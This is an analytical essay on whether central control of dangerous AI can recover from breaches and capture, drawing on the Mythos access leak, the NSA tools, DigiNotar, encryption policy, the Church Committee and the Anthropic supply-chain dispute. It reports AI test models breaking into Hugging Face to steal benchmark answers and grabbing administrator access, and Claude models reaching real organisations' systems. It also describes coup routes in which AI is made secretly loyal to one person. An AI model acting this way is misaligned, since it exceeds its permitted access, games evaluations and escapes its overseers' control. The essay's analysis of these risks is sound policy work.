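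The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She defended careful disclosure when deployed systems are at risk and their owners need time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. The two companies cited her in their statement and added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

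The companies' own discoveries support her. They did not reveal whether they had found the same weaknesses, but two laboratories independently made discoveries of this kind within months. If a regime relies on a few people keeping such a secret, somebody else will probably discover it eventually, even if nobody leaks it.

To make the secret useless to a thief, the companies want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. An organisation's systems remain exposed until it moves them. If the weaknesses affect encryption, messages that somebody intercepted and stored before the change could remain readable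 even afterwards.

Central secrecy is therefore useful here mainly because it allows time for repairs elsewhere. If the details leaked, the companies could not make them secret again, but the repairs could still go ahead, though under more pressure and with some victims in the meantime.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find that merging the leading Western AI developers into one project could either raise or lower the risk of theft. Their paper, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is what they call a rough research note. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One possible argument for merging is that thieves would have fewer targets if fewer organisations held dangerous models.

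A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one of several smaller projects, and probably better access to the government's expertise. But it would be a more tempting target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Every additional employee or building is also another way in, so a single project much larger than all the separate ones put together could be easier to enter than they were.

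Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but that the motive to steal them would be stronger. They expect the added difficulty to matter more for weak thieves, and the stronger motive to matter more for China, which has the means to mount a serious attack. Centralisation is therefore more likely to slow the spread of dangerous models to many actors than to stop a theft by China. They also think the government could provide or require good security at several companies, so merging them may be unnecessary.

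The obvious objection is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. If four companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to rob only one of them. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 0.19

So attacks could make a single project more than three times as likely to be robbed as each separate company, and theft would still be less likely overall.

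The security of the weakest company can matter more than the number of companies. If three companies each have a 2 percent chance of being robbed and a fourth has a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one is robbed is about 20 percent. Bringing the fourth up to the standard of the others cuts that to about 8 percent without a merger. This is the argument for the common security requirements that Hadshar and Davidson have in mind, and it depends on a government being able to enforce them on the company least willing to comply.

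The objection is also weaker when the companies' models differ in capability. A badly protected developer whose best model is a year behind is the easiest to steal from, but its weights are worth less to the thief. Theft would be a much bigger problem if the company with the strongest model had the weakest security.

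## Four breaches compared: who noticed, how soon, and what was recovered

Past breaches show how quickly owners notice a loss and how much they recover. Two of the best documented involved AI companies in 2026. Two older breaches did not involve AI, but their consequences have had years to appear. In one, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a set of hacking tools. In the other, an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites.

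### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of outsiders began using it. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. One member worked for a contractor that worked with Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used this person's credentials to get in.

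The public learned of the intrusion two weeks later from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and a source who feared reprisal. The group had been using the model regularly and proved it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was "investigating a report" of access through a contractor's systems. This wording suggests that Anthropic heard of the intrusion from the journalists, though it may already have suspected it.

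As far as anyone has reported, the group never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could end its access by cancelling the credentials. The Next Web gives no date for this. The company said it had no evidence that the intruders had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems.

It cannot take back any answers the group saved. In tests, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks, so intruders who wanted such attacks could have collected many in two weeks. Bloomberg's source said the group did not use the model for cybersecurity. If so, the breach probably did little lasting damage, but only because the intruders chose not to use it that way.

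The failure was partial, because only about 50 organisations and one uninvited group had the model. The Next Web says the breach undermines the plan to give defenders a head start "without entirely defeating it", which seems right. But any employee or contractor at an approved organisation could give an outsider access.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were being tested on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models broke in to get the benchmark's solutions, having inferred that Hugging Face might store them.

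In this case, OpenAI lost control over what its own models did to other people's computers, though no outsider stole anything from it. Any regime for controlling dangerous capabilities has to prevent this as well as theft. OpenAI was still running the models, so it could switch them off once it knew.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports 17,613 actions by the models between 9 and 13 July. About 44 percent of them fell on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That day, the models entered the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service. OpenAI found that they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one place to holding administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer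 content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from noise in security alerts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on about 11 July.

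The response could still have been faster. According to noze, several security tools had registered signs of the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect these signs in time or treat them as urgent enough. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, even at weekends. It also fixed the flaws the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the models had tampered with the software it publishes.

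Hugging Face had to work out which credentials the models had taken before it could replace them, but the models had encrypted much of their traffic. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), its staff gave the logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused a large part of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines.

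GLM-5.2 helped decrypt the traffic, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that turned up after decryption. A company that stopped there might have left most of the stolen credentials working. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials off other companies' servers.

The episode is good evidence that restrictions on a model can delay a defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need open-weight models in particular. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders less restricted access, and a hosted model might have done the same work if Hugging Face had already been in the programme. Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have chosen and checked a model they can run themselves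 before an incident happens.

The companies' accounts of who noticed are compatible, but OpenAI's first version flattered OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in a 21 July post that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it. The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI did not say how long the models had had access before anyone detected them.

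The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected. On 19 July, the models' separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm there. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI traced the break-in internally a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

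Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a harsher account from Reuters, whose sources said that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. They also said that the two companies first communicated on 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. That date conflicts with the enquiry of 17 July, unless the sources meant the first conversation about who was to blame. OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

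OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that models had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, two days before the first action in Hugging Face's log. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The monitoring worked at least twice, but the people who received the alarms underestimated them.

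Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July, so finding them all took nine days even though the models were on OpenAI's own premises.

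Some of the copied data may be beyond recovery. The models uploaded a private archive to a public dataset in five encrypted parts, and anyone who downloaded those parts could still have them. Otherwise the damage was small, partly because the models were only looking for test answers. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the models sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A criminal with the same ability to run code on 41 production servers might have wiped them or demanded a ransom.

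### The NSA's attack tools, 2016 to 2017

The NSA kept a secret collection of software flaws and programs to attack them. One program, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's tools and offered to auction others. On 14 April 2017 the group published EternalBlue online.

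Nobody has publicly established who took the tools or when. The newest files in the first release dated from 2013. Reuters reported in September 2016 that someone working for the NSA had left tools on an outside computer about three years earlier and had soon admitted it. According to the report, the agency did not warn the companies whose products were at risk. Everyone else learned of the breach when the Shadow Brokers announced it.

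The Washington Post reported that the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before EternalBlue leaked, so computers patched by then were already safe from it.

Many computers did not have the patch. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, and that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The health service estimated that it cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

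An outsider, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins, stopped the first wave of WannaCry on the same day. He noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it to track the infection. This turned out to switch the program off. Microsoft also released emergency patches for versions of Windows it no longer supported.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the original patch. The attackers, whom the US and British governments later identified as the Russian military, first distributed it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya used EternalBlue but also collected passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could pass it on to patched ones in the same network. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days,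 but the attack still cost it up to $300 million.

The NSA lost its secret permanently, but the leak left people unprotected mainly where the patch had not arrived. The secrecy had only partly protected them, because for years it also left every Windows user exposed to anyone else who found the same flaw. This supports Buterin's complaint that the centre is often the source of the risk.

### DigiNotar, 2011

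When a browser connects to a bank or an email service, it checks a certificate, a small file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. In 2011 browsers trusted hundreds of authorities, and almost any of them could vouch for any site. An attacker needed to compromise only one, even though control was spread among many organisations.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and from 10 July issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, 32 days after the break-in. It cancelled the false certificates it could find but missed the Google one. It hired a security firm but did not tell the browser makers or the public.

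Throughout August, somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated for the Dutch government, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered it, nearly all of them Iranian. Most browsers accepted the certificate, but Google's Chrome showed a warning because Google had recently given it a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August an Iranian user asked about the warning on a Google help forum.

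The response then took days. DigiNotar cancelled the certificate on 29 August, and Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced that their products would stop trusting the company. The browser makers rejected everything DigiNotar had signed, real or false, because its records were too unreliable to show how many false certificates existed.

This remedy also caused problems for the many Dutch government websites that used DigiNotar's certificates. Mozilla at first made an exception for them, but withdrew it after Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached DigiNotar's systems for issuing government certificates. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week to give officials time to replace their certificates. The government took over DigiNotar's operations on 3 September, and the company went bankrupt on 20 September.

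The browser updates protected users who installed them from the false certificates, but nobody could restore the privacy of the Iranians whose email the attackers may have read. For a political dissident, that could have been the most serious loss.

### The cases side by side

| | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face | NSA tools | DigiNotar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner lost | Exclusive access to a hosted model | Control of models under test | Secrecy of attack tools | Control over certificates |
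| Time before the breach was noticed | Up to 14 days | About a day for Hugging Face, 11 days for OpenAI | Unknown, perhaps years | 32 days for DigiNotar, 72 for the public |
| Who noticed | Bloomberg, through a source | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Perhaps the NSA; the Shadow Brokers told the public | DigiNotar, then an Iranian user |
| Remedy | Cancelling the credentials | New credentials, rebuilt systems, models shut down | Patches | Browser makers withdrew trust |
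| Beyond recovery | Any saved answers | Possibly some copied data | The published tools and the victims' losses | The users' privacy and the company |
| Help from outsiders | Bloomberg's report | Detection by the victim, analysis with GLM-5.2 | Microsoft's patch, Hutchins's discovery | The user's question, the browser updates |

The two AI cases are both counterexamples to the claim that central control always fails completely and permanently, and one is enough to refute it. DigiNotar comes closest to supporting the claim, because the company permanently lost its ability to do its job. But it was one certificate authority among hundreds, and the web could do without it. Whether the failure was complete therefore depends on whether the regime is the company or the whole certificate system.

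Outsiders helped in every case, and they ranged from individuals to large companies. A forum user and a lone researcher made two of the most valuable discoveries. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, which could each change the software on huge numbers of computers, made the largest repairs. In DigiNotar's case, a few companies with highly centralised power repaired the damage from one failed authority.

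### Why the cases give no rate

Four cases are too few to show how often breaches end this well. Even if they were a random sample of all breaches, and none counted as both complete and permanent, the sample would be compatible with half of all breaches being both. If p is the true share of breaches that are complete and permanent, the chance of seeing none in four is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 0.53.

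The four breaches are also not a random sample, because they became famous only after somebody noticed them. The Discord group showed its access to reporters, the Shadow Brokers advertised what they had, and OpenAI's models left thousands of traces. A list of famous cases would not include a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Counting only known thefts can greatly overstate how often owners contain them. Suppose thieves succeed ten times, and the owners notice five of the thefts and contain four of those. The containment rate among known cases would be 80 percent. If the owners never contain the thefts they miss, the true rate is 40 percent.

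The NSA case includes an example of quiet use. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group that others have linked to China, had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools after seeing the NSA use them in an attack. For almost three years, public accounts of the affair had left out Buckeye, which may have been the most capable group that had the tools.

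Lists of known breaches also leave out some successes, because a company that spots a stolen login within an hour and cancels it has little reason to make the incident public. Adding these cases might make central control look better on average, but it would do little to reassure anyone about skilled thieves, who are the hardest to notice and the most able to use what they take.

Owners can reduce the problem by searching their own records. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began such a search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In about 141,000 records of hacking tests, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. One model had published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded.

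The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months, and it started looking for such incidents only after a competitor's accident. It could find this one only because the model had been running in Anthropic's own tests, which would not be the case if someone had stolen the weights and were running the model elsewhere.

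## Capture and abuse that politics has reversed

The people who run a central control regime can respond when a thief takes a login or a file. But in cases of capture and abuse, those people are themselves the problem, and someone outside has to step in, usually a court, a legislature or the voters. These outsiders have often succeeded, though rarely quickly, so Premise 3, that nobody can restore a failed regime, is not always true of capture and abuse.

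### Who takes over, and who can stop them

A regulator is captured by industry when the companies it supervises come to steer it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because each company gains a lot from a favourable rule while each customer loses too little to fight it. A captured AI licensing board might demand tests that only the two largest developers can afford.

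A ruling faction captures the regime when a president, party or army takes control of it and uses it against opponents, for instance by refusing licences to companies that serve those opponents. Abuse involves no takeover, so the successors of the officials responsible may behave well.

Reversing any of these takes someone who can see what is happening, someone free to say so, a body with the power to act, and officials who obey that body.

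| | Capture by industry | Capture by a ruling faction | Abuse by lawful officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Rival companies, economists | Almost anyone, once opponents start losing licences | Sometimes only insiders |
| Who is free to say so | Most outsiders | Journalists and opposition parties, while they can still work | Victims, if they know; insiders, at the risk of prosecution |
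| Who has power to act | The legislature | Courts and voters, unless the faction controls them too | Courts, the legislature, a superior |
| Will officials obey? | Usually | Doubtful | Usually, sometimes after delay |

Industry capture tends to last because few people choose candidates based on the rules for licensing boards, so the legislature has the power to end it but little reason to. Secret abuse lasts because nobody who would object knows about it. A ruling faction is the most dangerous of the three because it can attack all four conditions at once. If it controls the police, it can frighten witnesses and ignore a judge.

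### How often countries recover

The best evidence on ruling factions comes from whole countries. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) studies periods of autocratization since 1900, in which a country became substantially less democratic. It uses a yearly score from 0 to 1 for each country's elections and political freedoms, and counts a period only if the score falls by at least 0.1 in total. It defines a reversal, or U-turn, as a period of autocratization closely followed by, and linked to, a period of democratization.

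Nord (2025) counted 198 periods of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, and 102 of them (52 percent) became U-turns, meaning that the decline was reversed. V-Dem, the Swedish institute that compiles the data, puts the share at 46 percent for periods that began in democracies. Capacity4dev's *U-turns* reports that most reversals came within about five years of the start of the decline. Only 11 percent of declines stopped before democracy broke down. The journal version of the study, published in 2025, put the share of U-turns at 73 percent for the last 30 years and found that about 90 percent of U-turns restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy.

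Many of these recoveries did not last. Among countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90 percent failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. The two findings are compatible because a country can regain its old score and then decline again. Repressive laws are part of the reason for these later declines, since a government can pass them during a short authoritarian period and its successors may find them hard to repeal.

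The definition of a U-turn also leaves out slow recoveries. Spain became a democracy after Franco died in 1975, but his dictatorship had lasted 36 years, too long for the decline to count as "closely followed" by a recovery. So the 48 percent of declines that did not become U-turns were not all permanent.

An AI agency is much smaller than a country. If a faction captures only the agency, the country's courts and elections still work and can probably correct the agency faster than these figures suggest. If the faction has captured the whole country, the agency is unlikely to recover before the country does. Some of the U-turns also depended on foreign intervention, which would be harder to arrange against a regime that the strongest powers run together.

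### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors began a criminal investigation in 1993 and dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges. Also in 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys. The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design in 1994, hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

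Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, and two of three appeal judges sided with Bernstein in May 1999. That September the appeals court withdrew their opinion so that more judges could hear the case. By then the Clinton administration had announced that it would drop most of the controls, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Judges had put pressure on the government, and so had software companies that were losing foreign customers, but the executive made the final decision.

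Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses this history to warn against extraordinary government action on new technology. The history is also evidence against premise 3, since the government overreached and then retreated about seven years after it began investigating Zimmermann. Conditions favoured a reversal, however, because the rules were public and the people they hurt included rich companies. Opponents could also protest openly, and some wore T-shirts printed with encryption code. Most of the officials seem to have believed that the controls would help the police, so it may be unfair to call the policy an abuse.

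Some of the damage outlasted the policy. Software makers had built deliberately weak encryption into their products to satisfy the export rules, and many never removed it. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on it.

### Secret surveillance and the Church Committee

Secrecy made the abuses of the American intelligence agencies last much longer. From 1945 the Army's codebreakers, and later the NSA, collected copies of international telegrams from the companies that carried them. The CIA opened Americans' mail for two decades. From 1956 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a programme to disrupt political groups. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself.

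Outsiders learned of COINTELPRO only because burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. The FBI ended the programme the next month. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War, and within five weeks the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate the agencies. The committee held hearings in 1975 and published its final report in April 1976.

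The NSA stopped collecting telegrams in May 1975, during the committee's investigation. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a special court's approval for most wiretaps aimed at spies and foreign agents within the country. The law came less than four years after Hersh's article and 33 years after the telegram collection began. Politicians acted fairly quickly once they knew about the abuse, but discovering it took most of those 33 years and depended on a crime and a newspaper's reporting.

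The committee could not recover everything. In 1973 Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, had ordered the destruction of most records of the agency's drug experiments, and King had died in 1968. The reforms also eroded. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps without the court's approval. The New York Times exposed the programme in 2005, and three years later Congress legalised much of it, with some supervision by the court.

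### The regulator that Congress abolished

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It never let a new company join the major long-distance airlines. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business and granted none.

The board had no power over flights within a single state. Pacific Southwest in California, and later Southwest in Texas, charged roughly half of what the airlines it regulated charged over similar distances, so economists could estimate how much the regulation cost passengers. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the difference in hearings in 1974 and 1975. President Carter then made Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, the board's chairman, and Kahn began loosening the rules. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October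 1978 over the objections of most large airlines. The board closed at the end of 1984, 46 years after it opened.

It is debatable whether the airlines had captured the board, because Congress had told it from the start to promote their business. The case is also an imperfect model for AI. Congress could abolish the board because a separate agency handled safety, but abolishing a captured AI regulator would remove whatever protection it still provided.

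The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a closer precedent. It promoted nuclear power and also judged whether reactors were safe, and critics said it put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Reactors remained regulated throughout the transition. The reform came about 20 years after the AEC began licensing private reactors.

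### The Anthropic designation

An unresolved dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows the process under way. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to accept all lawful uses, and it refused.

In a social media post that day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither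 man cited any legal authority.

The formal orders were narrower than Hegseth's post. They covered the use of Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's systems and on defence contracts, and left contractors free to use them for other work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon told its staff on 6 March to remove the products within 180 days. Quartz (2026) found that the government had never used the label against an American company before, and that Congress wrote both laws behind it to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries.

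The two laws have different review procedures, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts (Mayer Brown, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March, less than a month after the posts. The government appealed a week later, according to Anthropic's court brief (2026). In August the California court found that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

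On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, although Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed that harm, which they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk), against military needs during a war.

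On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, so the department could not be sure that it would work when needed. The judges also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This finding is hard to reconcile with the California court's view of the motive, although that court was reviewing a designation under a different law.

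The majority's reading of the law is open to doubt. Congress defined a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. That definition fits a hidden back door better than restrictions that a company openly insists on. The military can reasonably refuse a product whose maker may limit how it works, but it could have done so by ending the contract.

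Anthropic also asked the Pentagon on 17 April to withdraw the label, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the department reviewed its decision and kept it. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, more than three weeks before the Washington judges ruled, so even a later victory in court could not restore the lost time.

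Congress had an early chance to intervene. On 4 March, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to supply high-risk technology for uses that could harm Americans. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that a House committee rejected it 25 to 16, along party lines. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, said he was wary of undercutting the government's authority and that a dispute over how the military may use a product does not make the government's response punitive.

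Later bills were mixed. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate defence bills. It lists a provision for human oversight of military AI, but also one that would let the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. The second would strengthen the kind of power that Anthropic was fighting in court.

In the November elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A Democratic committee could demand the Pentagon's internal messages about Anthropic, and Liccardo's amendment would have a much better chance in the committee that rejected it. The amendment would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The officials who made the designation still run the Pentagon.

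Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. After nine months, Anthropic had defeated one designation in a trial court and remained subject to the other.

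The designation covered only military purchases, so Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else. The June export controls affected far more people but lasted only 18 days, because the department that imposed them chose to withdraw them. Officials can undo an order in an afternoon if they want to, but when they want to keep it, opponents have to go through courts or elections, which are slow.

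### How much comfort the record gives

Like the famous breaches, these cases include only what someone exposed. The NSA's telegram programme ran for 30 years, and it might have run longer without the burglary and Hersh's reporting. This problem affects the V-Dem figures less, because a country can hardly hide that it has stopped holding free elections. Those figures suggest that reversal is common but far from certain.

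Treating political reversal as a race between containment and spread gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Suppose a faction captures a control regime once every 20 years on average. If no capture were ever reversed, the chance of at least one lasting capture within ten years would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. If 46 percent were reversed, as with the democratic declines in V-Dem's data, it would be 1 − e^(−0.27), or about 24 percent. The capture rate is invented, and the second figure is probably too high, because some of the declines not counted as reversed stopped early or ended decades later. Even so, political recovery lowers the risk much less than prompt containment lowers the risk from a stolen login.

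Delay also does more harm in some cases than in others. Airline passengers overpaid for 40 years, but that was survivable. A faction that controlled an AI regime for five years could do far more harm if it used restricted models to spy on opponents or attack their computers. Whether AI could remove the conditions that make reversal possible is a separate question.

In each completed reversal, much of the pressure came from people and companies the offending officials did not control, including burglars, reporters, a graduate student and airlines outside the board's jurisdiction. A national licensing board would face similar outsiders. The joint council that Scher and colleagues propose would face fewer, because no higher court could overrule the United States and China together, and no large AI industry would operate outside the council's rules to provide a comparison. If the two governments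 jointly abused their powers, the abuse would most likely be corrected through a quarrel between them or a change of government in one.

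## When capture could become permanent

Countries have reversed about half of their democratic declines, but all the completed reversals happened while rulers still needed other people to carry out their orders. If advanced AI ends that dependence, that record may be a poor guide to what would follow the capture of an AI regime.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* lists four ways for a ruling group to lose power: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a strong and discontented group forms beneath it, or it loses the will to rule. The economist Bryan Caplan uses this list in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The strongest argument that capture could become permanent is that AI could prevent all four. Machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might side with a revolt. Surveillance could expose discontented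 insiders before they organise. AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler has died or lost the will to rule. And if the regime covered the whole world, there would be no foreigners to conquer it.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

In February 1986, Philippine marines held their fire when crowds blocked their way to rebel soldiers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

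Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check. AI systems that could do these jobs might be "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because machines could do the strikers' work.

The paper describes several ways to get such an army. A head of state, who is often already the formal commander of the armed forces, could insist that military AI follow the commander's orders. The head of an AI company could secretly tell the systems that do the company's research to make the next generation loyal to its chief executive. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them was running the army's drones. Somebody with exclusive access to a much better hacking model could take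 over military systems that other people had built honestly. A captured control regime would be well placed to try this last route, because it decides who may use the most dangerous models and could reserve them for itself.

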